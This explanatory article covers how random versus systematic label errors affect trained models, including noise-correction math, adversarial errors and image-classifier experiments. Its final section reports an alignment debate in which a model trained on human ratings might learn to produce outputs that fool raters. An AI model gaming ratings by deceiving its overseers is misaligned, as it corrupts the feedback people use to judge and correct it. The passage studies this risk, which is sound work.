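# How Systematic Errors in Supervision Teach AI Models Consistent Mistakes

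## What separates random errors in supervision from systematic ones?

Most AI models learn from examples that pair an input with a desired output. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A chatbot learns from questions with example answers, and later from people's judgments of its own answers. These signals are called supervision, and they all contain mistakes, because people get tired and the programs that check answers have bugs. Some mistakes have almost no effect on the trained model, while others reappear in its output as reliably as correct answers do. Which of these happens depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether they follow a pattern.

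### What training rewards

At each training step, the model takes an input and assigns a probability to every possible output. The training example supplies a target, the output the model should have produced. A penalty measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that penalty. The usual penalty is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target. If a spam filter gives "spam" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if the target is "spam" and 2.3 if the target is "good".

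Language models train the same way, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the target. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn that such a model produces the most likely continuation, which may not be true.

Log loss makes the reason easy to see. Suppose that 100 emails look alike to a filter and that 80 of them carry the label "spam". If the filter gives "spam" the probability *p* for all of them, its average penalty is

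−0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*)

The average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.8, where it is 0.50, compared with 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.93 at *p* = 0.99. Training therefore pulls the model towards the frequency of each target among inputs it cannot tell apart, whether or not those targets are correct.

Supervision takes four main forms. A label sorts an input into a category. A demonstration is a full example of the wanted behaviour, such as a summary a person wrote for the model to imitate. A preference records which of two outputs a rater judged better. An automatic grade comes from a program, such as one that runs the model's code against tests. Preferences and grades usually provide a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Any of the four can contain errors, but labels are the simplest case.

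### Kinds of label noise

A supervision error is random if nothing in the model's input predicts it, and systematic if something does. In *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, Frénay and Kabán (2014) draw a finer distinction, classifying label noise, or errors in labels, by what the chance of an error depends on.

With symmetric noise, every example has the same chance of being mislabelled, as when a faulty file transfer flips one label in ten at random across a mailbox. With class-conditional noise, the chance depends only on the true class. For example, a mail service that counts every unreported message as good will mislabel a lot of spam and very little good mail. With instance-dependent noise, the chance depends on the particular input, as when people mark newsletters as spam far more often than letters from friends. Kolcz and Cormack (2009), in *Genre-based decomposition of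 email class noise*, found that labelling errors in real email varied substantially with the content of the message, although studies of data cleaning often assume a uniform rate.

Symmetric noise is random in the strict sense. Class-conditional noise is partly predictable, because a model that can recognise spam can also predict where errors are likely. If there are two clearly distinct classes, most labels in each class are still correct as long as each class's error rate is below one half (mathematicians have worked out more exact conditions). With instance-dependent noise, the error rate can reach 100% for a recognisable group of inputs even when the overall rate is low.

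These categories describe how the errors arose. What a model learns from them also depends on the information that it receives.

### A thousand emails

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 emails, half spam and half good, and the text of each makes clear which it is. In one copy of the dataset, a fault flips 200 labels at random. In another copy, the only wrong labels are on the 200 messages from one mailing list, 100 good and 100 spam, because whoever labelled them swapped the two codes.

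In the copy with random flips, about 80% of the spam-like emails are labelled "spam", and the other 20% can't be distinguished by any word, date or address. The filter learns to assign such emails a spam probability near 0.8. Since it acts on the more probable label, it still sorts practically every new email correctly, but it is less confident and needs more examples than it would with clean labels. This assumes that the filter pools evidence from similar emails. A model with enough capacity can instead memorise the wrong labels one by one.

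In the copy with the mislabelled sender, a filter that reads the address learns to reverse its usual verdict for every email from that list. It will send the list's real announcements to the spam folder and let its junk through, with a probability close to 1 each time. More data with the same error would only reinforce the rule.

If we delete the sender's address from that second copy, the labels stay the same, but the filter can't distinguish the 200 mistakes from random flips. One in five spam-like emails and one in five good ones have the wrong label, and nothing shows which. A filter trained on this version handles the list's mail correctly. Whether a mistake is random or systematic therefore depends on whether the model has the feature that predicts it. Giving a model more information normally improves it, but can also turn harmless noise into a learned mistake. Deleting the address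 may achieve little if the list has a standard footer that still identifies it.

| Training data | Match with new labels that contain the same kind of error | Match with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | about 80% | about 100% |
| One sender mislabelled, address visible | about 100% | about 80% |
| One sender mislabelled, address hidden | about 80% | about 100% |

A developer who has only the flawed labels to test against would pick the worst of these filters.

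Hiding the feature does not always prevent the error. Suppose the 200 messages are all good newsletters, and people marked every one as spam. Without the address, the filter learns from 500 good-looking emails, 300 of them labeled "good", so "good" still wins by 60% to 40%. If 260 of the 500 were newsletters, "spam" would win, and the filter would reject good mail from every sender.

Real human mistakes can behave largely like random noise if the learner has suitable settings. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, used 80,476 emails with labels from web volunteers and more careful reference labels from the organisers of a spam-filtering competition. The volunteers' labels contradicted the reference labels on 6.9% of the emails. A filter trained on the volunteers' labels had an error rate of 6.0% against the reference with its original setting,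 and 1.8% with a setting that kept it from fitting each label closely.

An earlier study by Sculley and Cormack found that natural label errors harmed spam filters more than artificial random ones. Cormack and Kołcz dispute this, arguing that filters do about as well on both and that errors in the test labels distorted the earlier result for the best filter. Similar performance on both is compatible with errors that depend on content. A group of emails with a 30% error rate is easy to distinguish from one with a 2% rate, but most labels in both groups are right.

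### Where patterned human errors come from

Several papers from 2026 treat labelling as a form of measurement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes how a team defines a concept, builds an instrument for it out of guidelines and annotators (the people or programs that do the labelling), and applies the instrument to each item. The team then checks whether the measurements are reliable, meaning repeatable, and valid, meaning correct. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

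Whether random or systematic errors do more harm depends on how the data is used. A scale that always reads two kilos heavy still tracks changes in weight. In a simulated regression by Fang and colleagues, where the true slope was 0.50, a constant upward shift in the predictor left the estimate at 0.49, while random errors lowered it to 0.29. But a model that has to reproduce the readings themselves will also reproduce the extra two kilos.

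Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers on annotation teams, and distinguished five sources of annotation problems. The annotator may fail to follow the instructions. The instructions may not settle the case, or the data may contain too little information to settle it. The answer may depend on the annotator's own values and beliefs. Or the wrong sort of annotator may have done the work, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences.

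Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break the error in a single label into a sum:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the annotator + momentary lapse

A model is more likely to learn errors caused by an item's difficulty than errors caused by an annotator's habits or momentary lapses, because difficulty is a property of the input, which the model also receives. The model can still learn an annotator's habit if that person labelled a recognisable part of the data or if most of the other annotators share the habit. Momentary lapses mostly act as noise.

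To test the scheme, Chew and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. Part of that connection is built in, because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotators' own labelling patterns. "Wrong" also meant a departure from the consensus, so the test could not detect a mistake that all four shared. When the team instead used each annotator's own later judgement as the standard, the differences between items nearly vanished and stable differences between annotators dominated.

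Ambiguity is hard to classify. Fang and colleagues count it as a cause of random error, whereas Chew and colleagues treat it as systematic. The two positions are closer than they look, because it can be predictable that annotators will have trouble with a sentence but not necessarily which reading they will choose. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk." If half the annotators think the bird can talk and half think the cage can, log loss teaches the model an even split between the two readings. If unclear guidelines or a common reading habit lead nearly everyone to the same reading, the model learns that reading as though it were fact.

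Fatigue can likewise cause random errors, when a tired annotator clicks carelessly, or systematic ones, when the annotator saves effort by using a shortcut. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mentioned both fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords instead of reading it carefully. The keywords are in the input, so a model can learn the shortcut instead of the task.

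Annotators' habits and beliefs also cause systematic errors. An annotator deciding whether "Yeah" in a conversation expresses agreement or only shows that the speaker is listening may lean heavily towards one answer. Someone with strong political views may consistently favour one label for contested statements. If all the annotators share a leaning, no label in the dataset will contradict it. The same is true of raters who choose between two chatbot answers.

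### Why agreement does not show that annotators are right

Teams seldom know the true labels, so they usually check whether annotators agree. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Many researchers in computational linguistics have treated 0.8 as the mark of good data, but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) stresses that agreement is an indicator of reliability, not an absolute measure of quality.

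In the example of the thousand emails, a kappa cut-off of 0.8 would reject the labels that train a good filter and accept those that train a bad one. Two annotators who each mislabel a random 20% of the messages will agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.36. Two annotators who both reverse the codes for the mailing list, and make no other mistakes, will agree on every message, so kappa is 1.

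In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta used simulation to study partial agreement. They generated 3,000 examples with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of them, and tested it on the rest against both sets of labels. When the errors were random, the network's predictions matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones, even at very low kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappa its accuracy was higher against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. This inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55 when inputs and labels were very strongly related, but it could appear even above 0.8 when the relation was weak.

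Shared mistakes occur in real data too. In the study by Cormack and Kołcz, each of 80,476 emails had two volunteer labels, which matched for 90% of the messages (a kappa of about 0.79). Both labels contradicted the reference on 1,467 messages. If the mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been about 379, so the volunteers evidently tended to mislabel the same emails. The reference may also be wrong for some of these emails. Cormack and Kołcz note that its makers may have used a different definition of spam, while Cormack and Kołcz themselves define the truth as the majority opinion of users. The volunteers' agreement doesn't show which definition is right.

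Efforts to raise agreement can make labels less valid. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team found single sentences hard to code consistently, so it switched to longer passages, expecting better agreement. After the switch, a claim that a lawyer repeated three times in one exchange counted only once, although the repetition may be what sways a jury.

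Having the same annotators label the data again only partly helps separate random errors from systematic ones. If they contradict their earlier labels, the cause may be a passing lapse, but a stable misunderstanding will produce the same wrong label twice. Replacing the annotators with several AI models doesn't solve the problem, because models that agree may not have judged independently. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) recommends models from different families, varied prompts and occasional human checks to reduce that risk.

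## When does mathematics say that errors in labels average out?

Training with log loss moves a model's predicted probabilities towards the frequencies of the labels it receives, including wrong ones. Suppose a spam filter cannot distinguish between the emails in a group, and a share *q* of them is labelled "spam". With enough data and flexibility, the filter will learn to give "spam" a probability of *q* for each email in the group.

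Whether errors average out depends on how *q* relates to η, the true share of spam in the group. If *q* and η are both above or both below one half, a filter that chooses the more probable label gives the same result as it would with perfect labels.

Suppose a mailbox holds 1,000 emails of three kinds, and a spam filter can recognise the kind but can't distinguish between emails of the same kind. All 300 fake lottery wins are spam. Of the 200 shop promotions, 80% are spam because most recipients never asked for them. The other 500 emails are personal messages, and 8% of those are spam from hacked accounts. The best possible filter rejects the lottery wins and promotions, keeps the personal messages, and is right 92% of the time. We can mislabel 200 of these emails in three ways.

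### One flip rate for every email

Let every label have the same chance ρ (rho) of being wrong. An email gets the label "spam" if it is spam and its label survives, or if it is good and its label flips:

*q* = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

*q* − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

As long as ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so *q* is above one half exactly when η is. The noise shrinks every group's distance from one half by the same factor. With ρ = 0.2, the spam probabilities for the three kinds of email go from 1.00, 0.80 and 0.08 to 0.80, 0.68 and 0.25. The filter still classifies each kind the same way, so its accuracy doesn't change.

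Smaller margins take more data to detect. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much more for a learner that has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong about a fraction *d* of the inputs disagrees with noisy labels at the rate

*d*(1 − ρ) + (1 − *d*)ρ = ρ + *d*(1 − 2ρ)

The correct rule disagrees with the labels at the rate ρ, which is *d*(1 − 2ρ) lower than the wrong rule's rate. Chance variation in a rate measured on *n* examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the number of examples needed to see this gap grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)². A flip rate of 20% multiplies that number by about 2.8, 40% by 25, and 49% by 2,500. At 50%, the labels carry no information. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the inverse-square growth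 to infinite families of rules, using a measure of the family's flexibility in place of the number of rules.

The learner doesn't need to know ρ in advance. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the rate ρ, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of ρ.

These results come with conditions. Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, even for very simple kinds of rule. The model must also be flexible enough. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which mild symmetric noise reduced low-capacity models, typically linear ones, to nearly random guessing. Such a model cannot match *q* separately for each kind of input, so it must compromise between them, and noise can change which compromise has the lowest penalty.

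The cut-off also has to be one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that a cut-off of *t* on the true probability corresponds to a cut-off of *t* + ρ(1 − 2*t*) on the observed one, and the two are equal only at *t* = ½. Suppose a clinic wants to recall every patient whose chance of a disease exceeds 10%, and its training labels have a 20% flip rate. The right cut-off on the model's output is then 26%. If the clinic leaves it at 10%, it will recall everybody, because at that flip rate the predicted probability never falls below 20%.

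### Different flip rates for the two classes

Now let *a* be the share of spam that carries the label "good", and *b* the share of good mail that carries the label "spam". The observed probability becomes

*q* = (1 − *a*)η + *b*(1 − η) = (1 − *a* − *b*)η + *b*

Suppose a fraction *a* of positive labels are flipped to negative, a fraction *b* of negative labels are flipped to positive, and η is the probability that an example's true label is positive. The probability that its noisy label is positive equals one half where η = (½ − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, this value of η is also one half. If they differ, the noise moves the decision threshold, as Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) show in *Learning with Noisy Labels*.

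If users of the mail service that counts every unreported message as good fail to report 40% of their spam, then *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, which again makes 200 wrong labels in the mailbox. The filter now marks an email as spam only if its true spam probability exceeds 0.83. Lottery wins are labeled spam with probability 0.60 and are still rejected, but promotions are labeled spam with probability 0.48 and get through. Accuracy drops from 92% to 80%, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't raise it.

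Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can undo the damage. As long as they add up to less than 1, *q* rises whenever η rises, so the noise preserves the order of the emails from least to most suspicious. Only the cut-off has to move, from one half to (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, which is 0.3 here. Promotions, at 0.48, are then above the cut-off and personal messages, at 0.05, are below it, so accuracy returns to 92%.

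Correcting the cut-off works even when most labels in one class are wrong. For example, if spam and good mail are clearly distinct, but 60% of the spam is labelled good and 10% of the good mail is labelled spam, the probability of being labelled spam is 0.4 for real spam and 0.1 for good mail. Both are below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so an uncorrected filter lets everything through. A filter with the corrected cut-off of 0.25 makes no mistakes.

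Natarajan and colleagues also give a correction that acts on the penalty during training. Write *L*(spam) and *L*(good) for the penalties that the model's prediction would get under each label. The corrected penalties are

- for an email labelled "spam": [(1 − *b*) *L*(spam) − *a* *L*(good)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)
- for an email labelled "good": [(1 − *a*) *L*(good) − *b* *L*(spam)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

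If *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, then on average six of ten spam emails that look alike are labelled "spam", and their corrected penalties add up to 10 *L*(spam) − 4 *L*(good). The four labelled "good" add 4 *L*(good), so the total is 10 *L*(spam), the same as ten correct labels would have produced. But dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* magnifies chance variation as the labels get noisier.

For more than two classes, Patrini and colleagues collect the flip rates in a transition matrix *T*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example of class *i* carries the label *j*. Their "backward" correction generalises the calculation above by multiplying the penalties by the inverse of *T*. In their "forward" correction, the model predicts probabilities for the true classes, the training program uses *T* to convert them into probabilities for the noisy labels, and an unmodified log loss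 compares those with the labels in the data. The loss is lowest when the model's predictions, before the conversion, equal the true probabilities. The forward correction did better than the backward correction in their experiments.

Developers rarely know the flip rates, and *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) calls this the bottleneck of such methods. But developers can estimate the rates from the noisy data. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) notes that the flip rate can't exceed the probability of the noisy label. In the mailbox, the lowest observed spam probability is 0.05, for personal messages, so *b* is at most 0.05. The highest is 0.60, for lottery wins, so *a* is at most 0.40. As an estimate of *a*, 0.40 is exact because every lottery win is spam. Patrini and colleagues rely on such "perfect examples", inputs that belong to their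 class with certainty. As an estimate of *b*, 0.05 is slightly too high because no group of emails is perfectly good, but the resulting cut-off of 0.32 still sorts all three groups correctly.

All this assumes many labels for each kind of input. A large neural network can treat every training example as unique. If each input has only one label, the model has no label frequencies to match, and it gets the lowest penalty by giving that label a probability of 1. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) supplied forward correction with the exact transition matrix, but the accuracy of their image classifiers still peaked early and then fell to the level of uncorrected training.

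### Flip rates that depend on the email

With instance-dependent noise, *a* and *b* may vary with the input *x*. The formula keeps its form, but the rates become functions:

*q*(*x*) = (1 − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)) η(*x*) + *b*(*x*)

Noise of this kind can still be harmless. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one. If the blur makes both possible mistakes equally likely, then *a*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) = ρ(*x*), and the equation for symmetric noise holds at each *x*. Menon and colleagues prove that the best classifier stays the same as long as ρ(*x*) is below one half everywhere. The blurry images only need more labels than the sharp ones.

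Where ρ(*x*) exceeds one half, 1 − 2ρ(*x*) is negative, and the observed probability falls on the wrong side of one half. If the mailbox's 200 errors all fall on the 200 promotions, every promotion has the wrong label. Their observed spam probability is then 0.20 instead of 0.80, and the filter lets them through. The other two groups have perfect labels. Overall accuracy is 80%, as it was with the unreported spam, but the estimation method that worked there now fails. The observed spam probability is 1.00 for lottery wins and 0.08 for personal messages, so the flip rates appear to be at most 0% for spam and 8% for legitimate mail. These estimates give a "corrected" cut-off of 0.54, which still classifies the promotions as legitimate.

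When most labels are wrong, more data makes the learner more likely to be wrong. Suppose all emails of a certain kind are spam, but annotators label them "good" 60% of the time. A learner that takes the majority label will be wrong 60% of the time with one label, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. If the annotators' error rate were 40%, these would be the learner's chances of being right.

The average error rate can hide such a group. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, *a* and *b*, which both belong to the category that the learner should identify. Item *a* appears 10% of the time and is mislabelled in 60% of cases. Item *b* appears 90% of the time and is mislabelled in 48% of cases. The average error rate, which is also the rate at which the correct rule disagrees with the labels, is 49.2%, just under one half. The rule that only *b* belongs disagrees with 47.2% of the labels,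 so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose the wrong rule.

### How much can a learner achieve by ignoring the noise?

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise* (the subtitle is "Ignorance Is Bliss"), measure the harm done by noise separately at each input. Their relative signal strength compares the margin in the noisy labels with the margin in the true ones. For two classes it is

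*r*(*x*) = (*q*(*x*) − ½) / (η(*x*) − ½), or 0 if that is negative

Under symmetric noise, the signal strength is 1 − 2ρ everywhere. In the mailbox with unreported spam, it is 0.2 for lottery wins and 0 for promotions. With more than two classes, the calculation divides the most probable class's lead over each other class in the noisy labels by the same lead in the true labels, and the smallest ratio is the signal strength. For example, if three classes have true probabilities of 0, 1 and 0 but noisy probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the second class leads the first by 0.3 instead of 1, and the signal strength is 0.3. If noise changes which class is the most probable, the strength is 0.

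Now choose a minimum strength κ (kappa), and let *w* be the share of inputs that fall short of it. Zhu and colleagues prove that a learner which simply minimises disagreements with the noisy labels will, on average, have an error rate above the best possible one by at most about

*w* + (1/κ) √(*V*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and *V* measures the flexibility of the family of rules (the formula leaves out a constant and a logarithmic factor). The second term is the ordinary cost of limited data, enlarged by weak signals, and it vanishes as *n* grows. The first term doesn't. They also prove that no learner can do much better on every problem with the same *w* and κ. With *K* classes, the worst-case excess error of any method is at least (1 − 1/*K*)*w* plus a term that shrinks at the same rate. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label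 Noise*, had reached a similar conclusion for two classes, with a lower bound proportional to the noise level.

In the mailbox example, promotions that are 80% spam with every label reversed produce the same data as promotions that are 20% spam with perfect labels. A cleverer method can't help if it sees only the data, because any method that gets one case right will get the other wrong.

"Near-optimal" therefore describes the worst case for a learner with no other information, so it doesn't contradict the corrections for class-conditional noise. Someone who knows that users leave 40% of their spam unreported and never report good mail can rule out most of the alternative explanations and recover the right verdict on promotions. A small set of carefully checked labels could do the same for promotions whose labels are reversed.

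Zhu and colleagues also establish when *w* can be zero, so that ignoring the noise does no harm in the long run. If every input belongs to one class with certainty, the correct label must be more probable than any single wrong one for each input. With ten classes, the correct label could have a probability of just 11% if the other nine shared the remaining 89% evenly. If inputs may be ambiguous, and the guarantee has to hold whatever the true probabilities are, the wrong labels must be spread evenly over the wrong classes and the error rate at each input must be the same for every true class. Otherwise, when two classes are almost equally probable, errors that favor one of them can make the less probable class look more probable. This is why promotions were misclassified when users left spam unreported, although most of the labels in each class were right.

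Even when people make many labeling errors, the correct label may still be the most probable one for most inputs. For a set of photographs in which 40% of the human labels were wrong, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the most probable label was wrong for at most 4% of the images. They call this figure a conjecture, and they got it by comparing a classifier trained on clean labels with one trained on noisy labels.

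### Errors chosen by an adversary

An opponent who picks the errors can do far more harm with far fewer of them. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an adversary who knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and who can replace a fraction β (beta) of the examples with anything at all. If the learner must get its error rate below ε (epsilon) in each class, they proved that β has to be smaller than

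ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, that means fewer than about 9% bad examples, whereas random flips are tolerable at any rate below 50%.

The proof sets up two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose two rules differ only on two rare kinds of email, *u* and *w*. Rule 1 classifies *u* as spam and *w* as good, and rule 2 does the reverse. If rule 1 is correct, let *u* make up a fraction ε of the real spam, and let the adversary insert a *w* labelled "spam" at every opportunity. The learner then finds *u* among the spam at a rate of (1 − β)ε and *w* at a rate of β. If rule 2 is correct, *u* and *w* swap roles. When β = (1 − β)ε, or equivalently β = ε/(1 + ε), both situations produce exactly the same spam, and a similar construction makes the good mail match too. The learner can therefore only guess which rule is correct, however much data it has.

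The formula implies that with 20% adversarial errors, no learning method can guarantee an error rate of 25% or less. But Kearns and Li found that if β is below ε/4, a rule that comes close to minimising disagreements with the training examples will reach the target, given enough examples. Annotators seldom try to ruin a model, so these figures describe the worst case for a given number of errors rather than the likely result.

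### The most probable answer and a sampled one

So far the filter has always acted on the more probable label. Language models often sample instead, picking each token at random in proportion to its probability. The same errors affect the two methods very differently. The figures below show the mailbox's observed spam probabilities and each method's accuracy against the truth, for a model that matches the label frequencies perfectly.

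| Labels | Lottery wins | Promotions | Personal messages | Accuracy, most probable label | Accuracy, sampled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 92% | 86% |
| 20% of all labels flipped at random | 1.00 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.25 | 92% | 72% |
| 40% of spam labelled good | 1.00 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.48 | 0.08 → 0.05 | 80% | 72% |
| Every promotion mislabelled | 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.08 | 80% | 79% |

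Random flips do no harm if the filter picks the more probable label. If it samples its labels, they lower its accuracy by 14 percentage points, because it repeats minority errors as often as they appeared in its training data. They then do more damage than the reversed promotions, partly because promotions already included both spam and good messages. If every group were entirely spam or entirely good, 200 errors of either kind would lower a sampling filter's accuracy by 20 points.

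The theory also distinguishes between identifying the most probable class and estimating the probability of every class. Feng and colleagues compare an ideal model trained on noisy labels with an ideal corrected one. The corrected model is more accurate only on inputs where the noise has changed the most probable class, but the uncorrected model's probabilities are off even where it picks the right class. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the two standards rank a pair of datasets differently. The true probabilities of three classes are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. The noisy probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 in one dataset and 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 in the other. The first dataset has a slightly higher signal strength, so it is the better guide to the most probable class. But it describes the whole distribution less accurately, and a model that samples from its probabilities will choose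 the first class five times as often as it should.

In a long text, small error rates add up. If a model makes 50 independent choices and each has a 2% chance of reproducing an error from the training data, a sampled text has a 64% chance of containing at least one. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, would avoid all of these errors. But it only avoids an error when a correct alternative is more probable, and the correct answers may be divided among several wordings. If 60% of the targets are right but split evenly between three phrasings, at 20% each, while the other 40% all repeat the same mistake, the mistake is the most probable answer.

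## What happens when neural networks are trained on wrong labels?

In theory, a classifier can learn from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested this on neural networks that classify images.

### A hundred random labels for every correct one

The team started with correctly labelled images and, for each one, added α (alpha) extra examples with labels chosen at random from all the classes. This kept the number of guaranteed correct examples the same as the noise increased. Earlier experiments had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. The test set had only clean labels.

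The team used the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). The table gives the best network's accuracy at each dataset's highest noise level. For ImageNet, an answer counts as right if the correct category is among the network's top five guesses.

| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Share of labels that are right | Share of each wrong class | Accuracy |
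|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% |

A label drawn at random from ten digits is right one time in ten, so a hundred random labels for pictures of a 3 include about ten 3s. Adding the one label guaranteed to be correct brings that to eleven, compared with about ten for each other digit. The network learned from that difference of one label. The ImageNet result is less surprising than it sounds because the 83% of labels that are wrong are spread over 999 categories, which makes the correct label about 200 times as common as any one wrong label.

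Larger networks were more accurate when trained with many random labels. With 100 random labels per correct one on MNIST, a four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images, got 91% right, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, got only 40%.

Networks can learn from such data because training averages over many examples before each adjustment. Random labels push the network in every direction and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all push the same way. For an image whose true class is *c*, the average penalty is proportional to

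−ln *p*(*c*) − (α/*m*) [ln *p*(1) + ln *p*(2) + … + ln *p*(*m*)]

where *m* is the number of classes and *p*(*k*) is the probability the network gives to class *k*. The second part comes from the noise, and it is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. Noise therefore makes the network less confident without favouring any particular wrong answer.

Rolnick and colleagues also trained a network on this averaged penalty directly, which imitates averaging over an unlimited number of examples at each step. Its accuracy on MNIST did not fall as α rose. With real noisy labels, accuracy did fall, but less when each step averaged over 256 examples than over 32. Much of the damage from random labels therefore comes from chance variation, which more averaging reduces.

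More data helps for the same reason. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 correctly labeled examples when each came with 10 noisy ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the noisy examples, the training sets totaled about 22,000 and 510,000.

These figures are close to what the theory of random flips predicts. With α random labels per correct one, the correct class's lead is only 1/(1 + α) of what it would be with clean labels. By the inverse-square rule, the total number of examples needed should grow as (1 + α)², and the number of guaranteed correct ones as 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should therefore multiply the correct labels needed by 51/11, or 4.6, and the measured factor was about 5. The same number of clean labels always gave better results than noisy ones.

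The design might have made the task too easy. Each image appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones, so a network could have averaged the labels for each image. To check, the team took 2,500 correctly labelled digits and attached the noisy labels either to the same images or to new ones. The results were practically identical, which means the network was combining labels from similar images. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so this check could cover at most 23 noisy labels per correct one. With longer training, networks can also memorise wrong labels, as those of Feng and colleagues did.

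### When one wrong label catches up

Real labelling errors are seldom spread evenly. People who misread a 4 are more likely to take it for a 9 than for a 0. Rolnick and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per correct one. With evenly spread noise, the correct digit gets about 14% of the labels and each wrong digit about 9.5%. They then gradually skewed the noise toward one wrong digit until its label was as common as the correct one.

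They tried three choices for the favoured wrong digit: the one that networks most often confuse with the correct digit, the one they least often confuse with it, and a random one. To find out which digits are easily confused, they trained the network repeatedly on a small part of the data and recorded its mistakes.

In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the favoured wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. Noise that favoured a random digit did slightly more harm than noise that favoured a similar one. Rolnick and colleagues suggest this may be why networks often do well on real datasets, where errors tend to favour related classes.

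When the two labels were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, according to AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's reading of the published curve. The theory predicts this drop because a network that sees two labels equally often can only guess between them. The experiment did not test what happens when the wrong label is more common, but the network should then learn to give that label nearly every time.

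### The dispute over human raters

Some years later, this experiment became evidence in an argument about training AI on human ratings. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky lists his reasons for thinking that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Point 20 is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of a rater's score accounts for those errors, so a model that learned to predict scores perfectly would predict high scores for outputs that fool people. Yudkowsky argues that the raters would die if a powerful system then maximised those scores.

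In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Doomimir, a character with similar views, debates a sceptic called Simplicia. Simplicia finds the argument plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with the MNIST result. She asks why biased ratings would make future AI deadly rather than slightly worse, if a network can learn digits from 20 noisy labels for every correct one. Doomimir never answers. In the comments, Wentworth called point 20 the standard answer, and Davis admitted he didn't properly understand it yet.

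Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agreed with Simplicia in the comments. Turner argued that a rule such as "label some of the ones as sevens, but fewer than half" is easy to describe, so it should count as the kind of error Yudkowsky had in mind. If such errors were as harmful as point 20 implies, accuracy should have dropped noticeably as they became more common, but it hardly did. Turner also cited experiments in which larger models did better than smaller ones when all learned from the same weaker model's labels.

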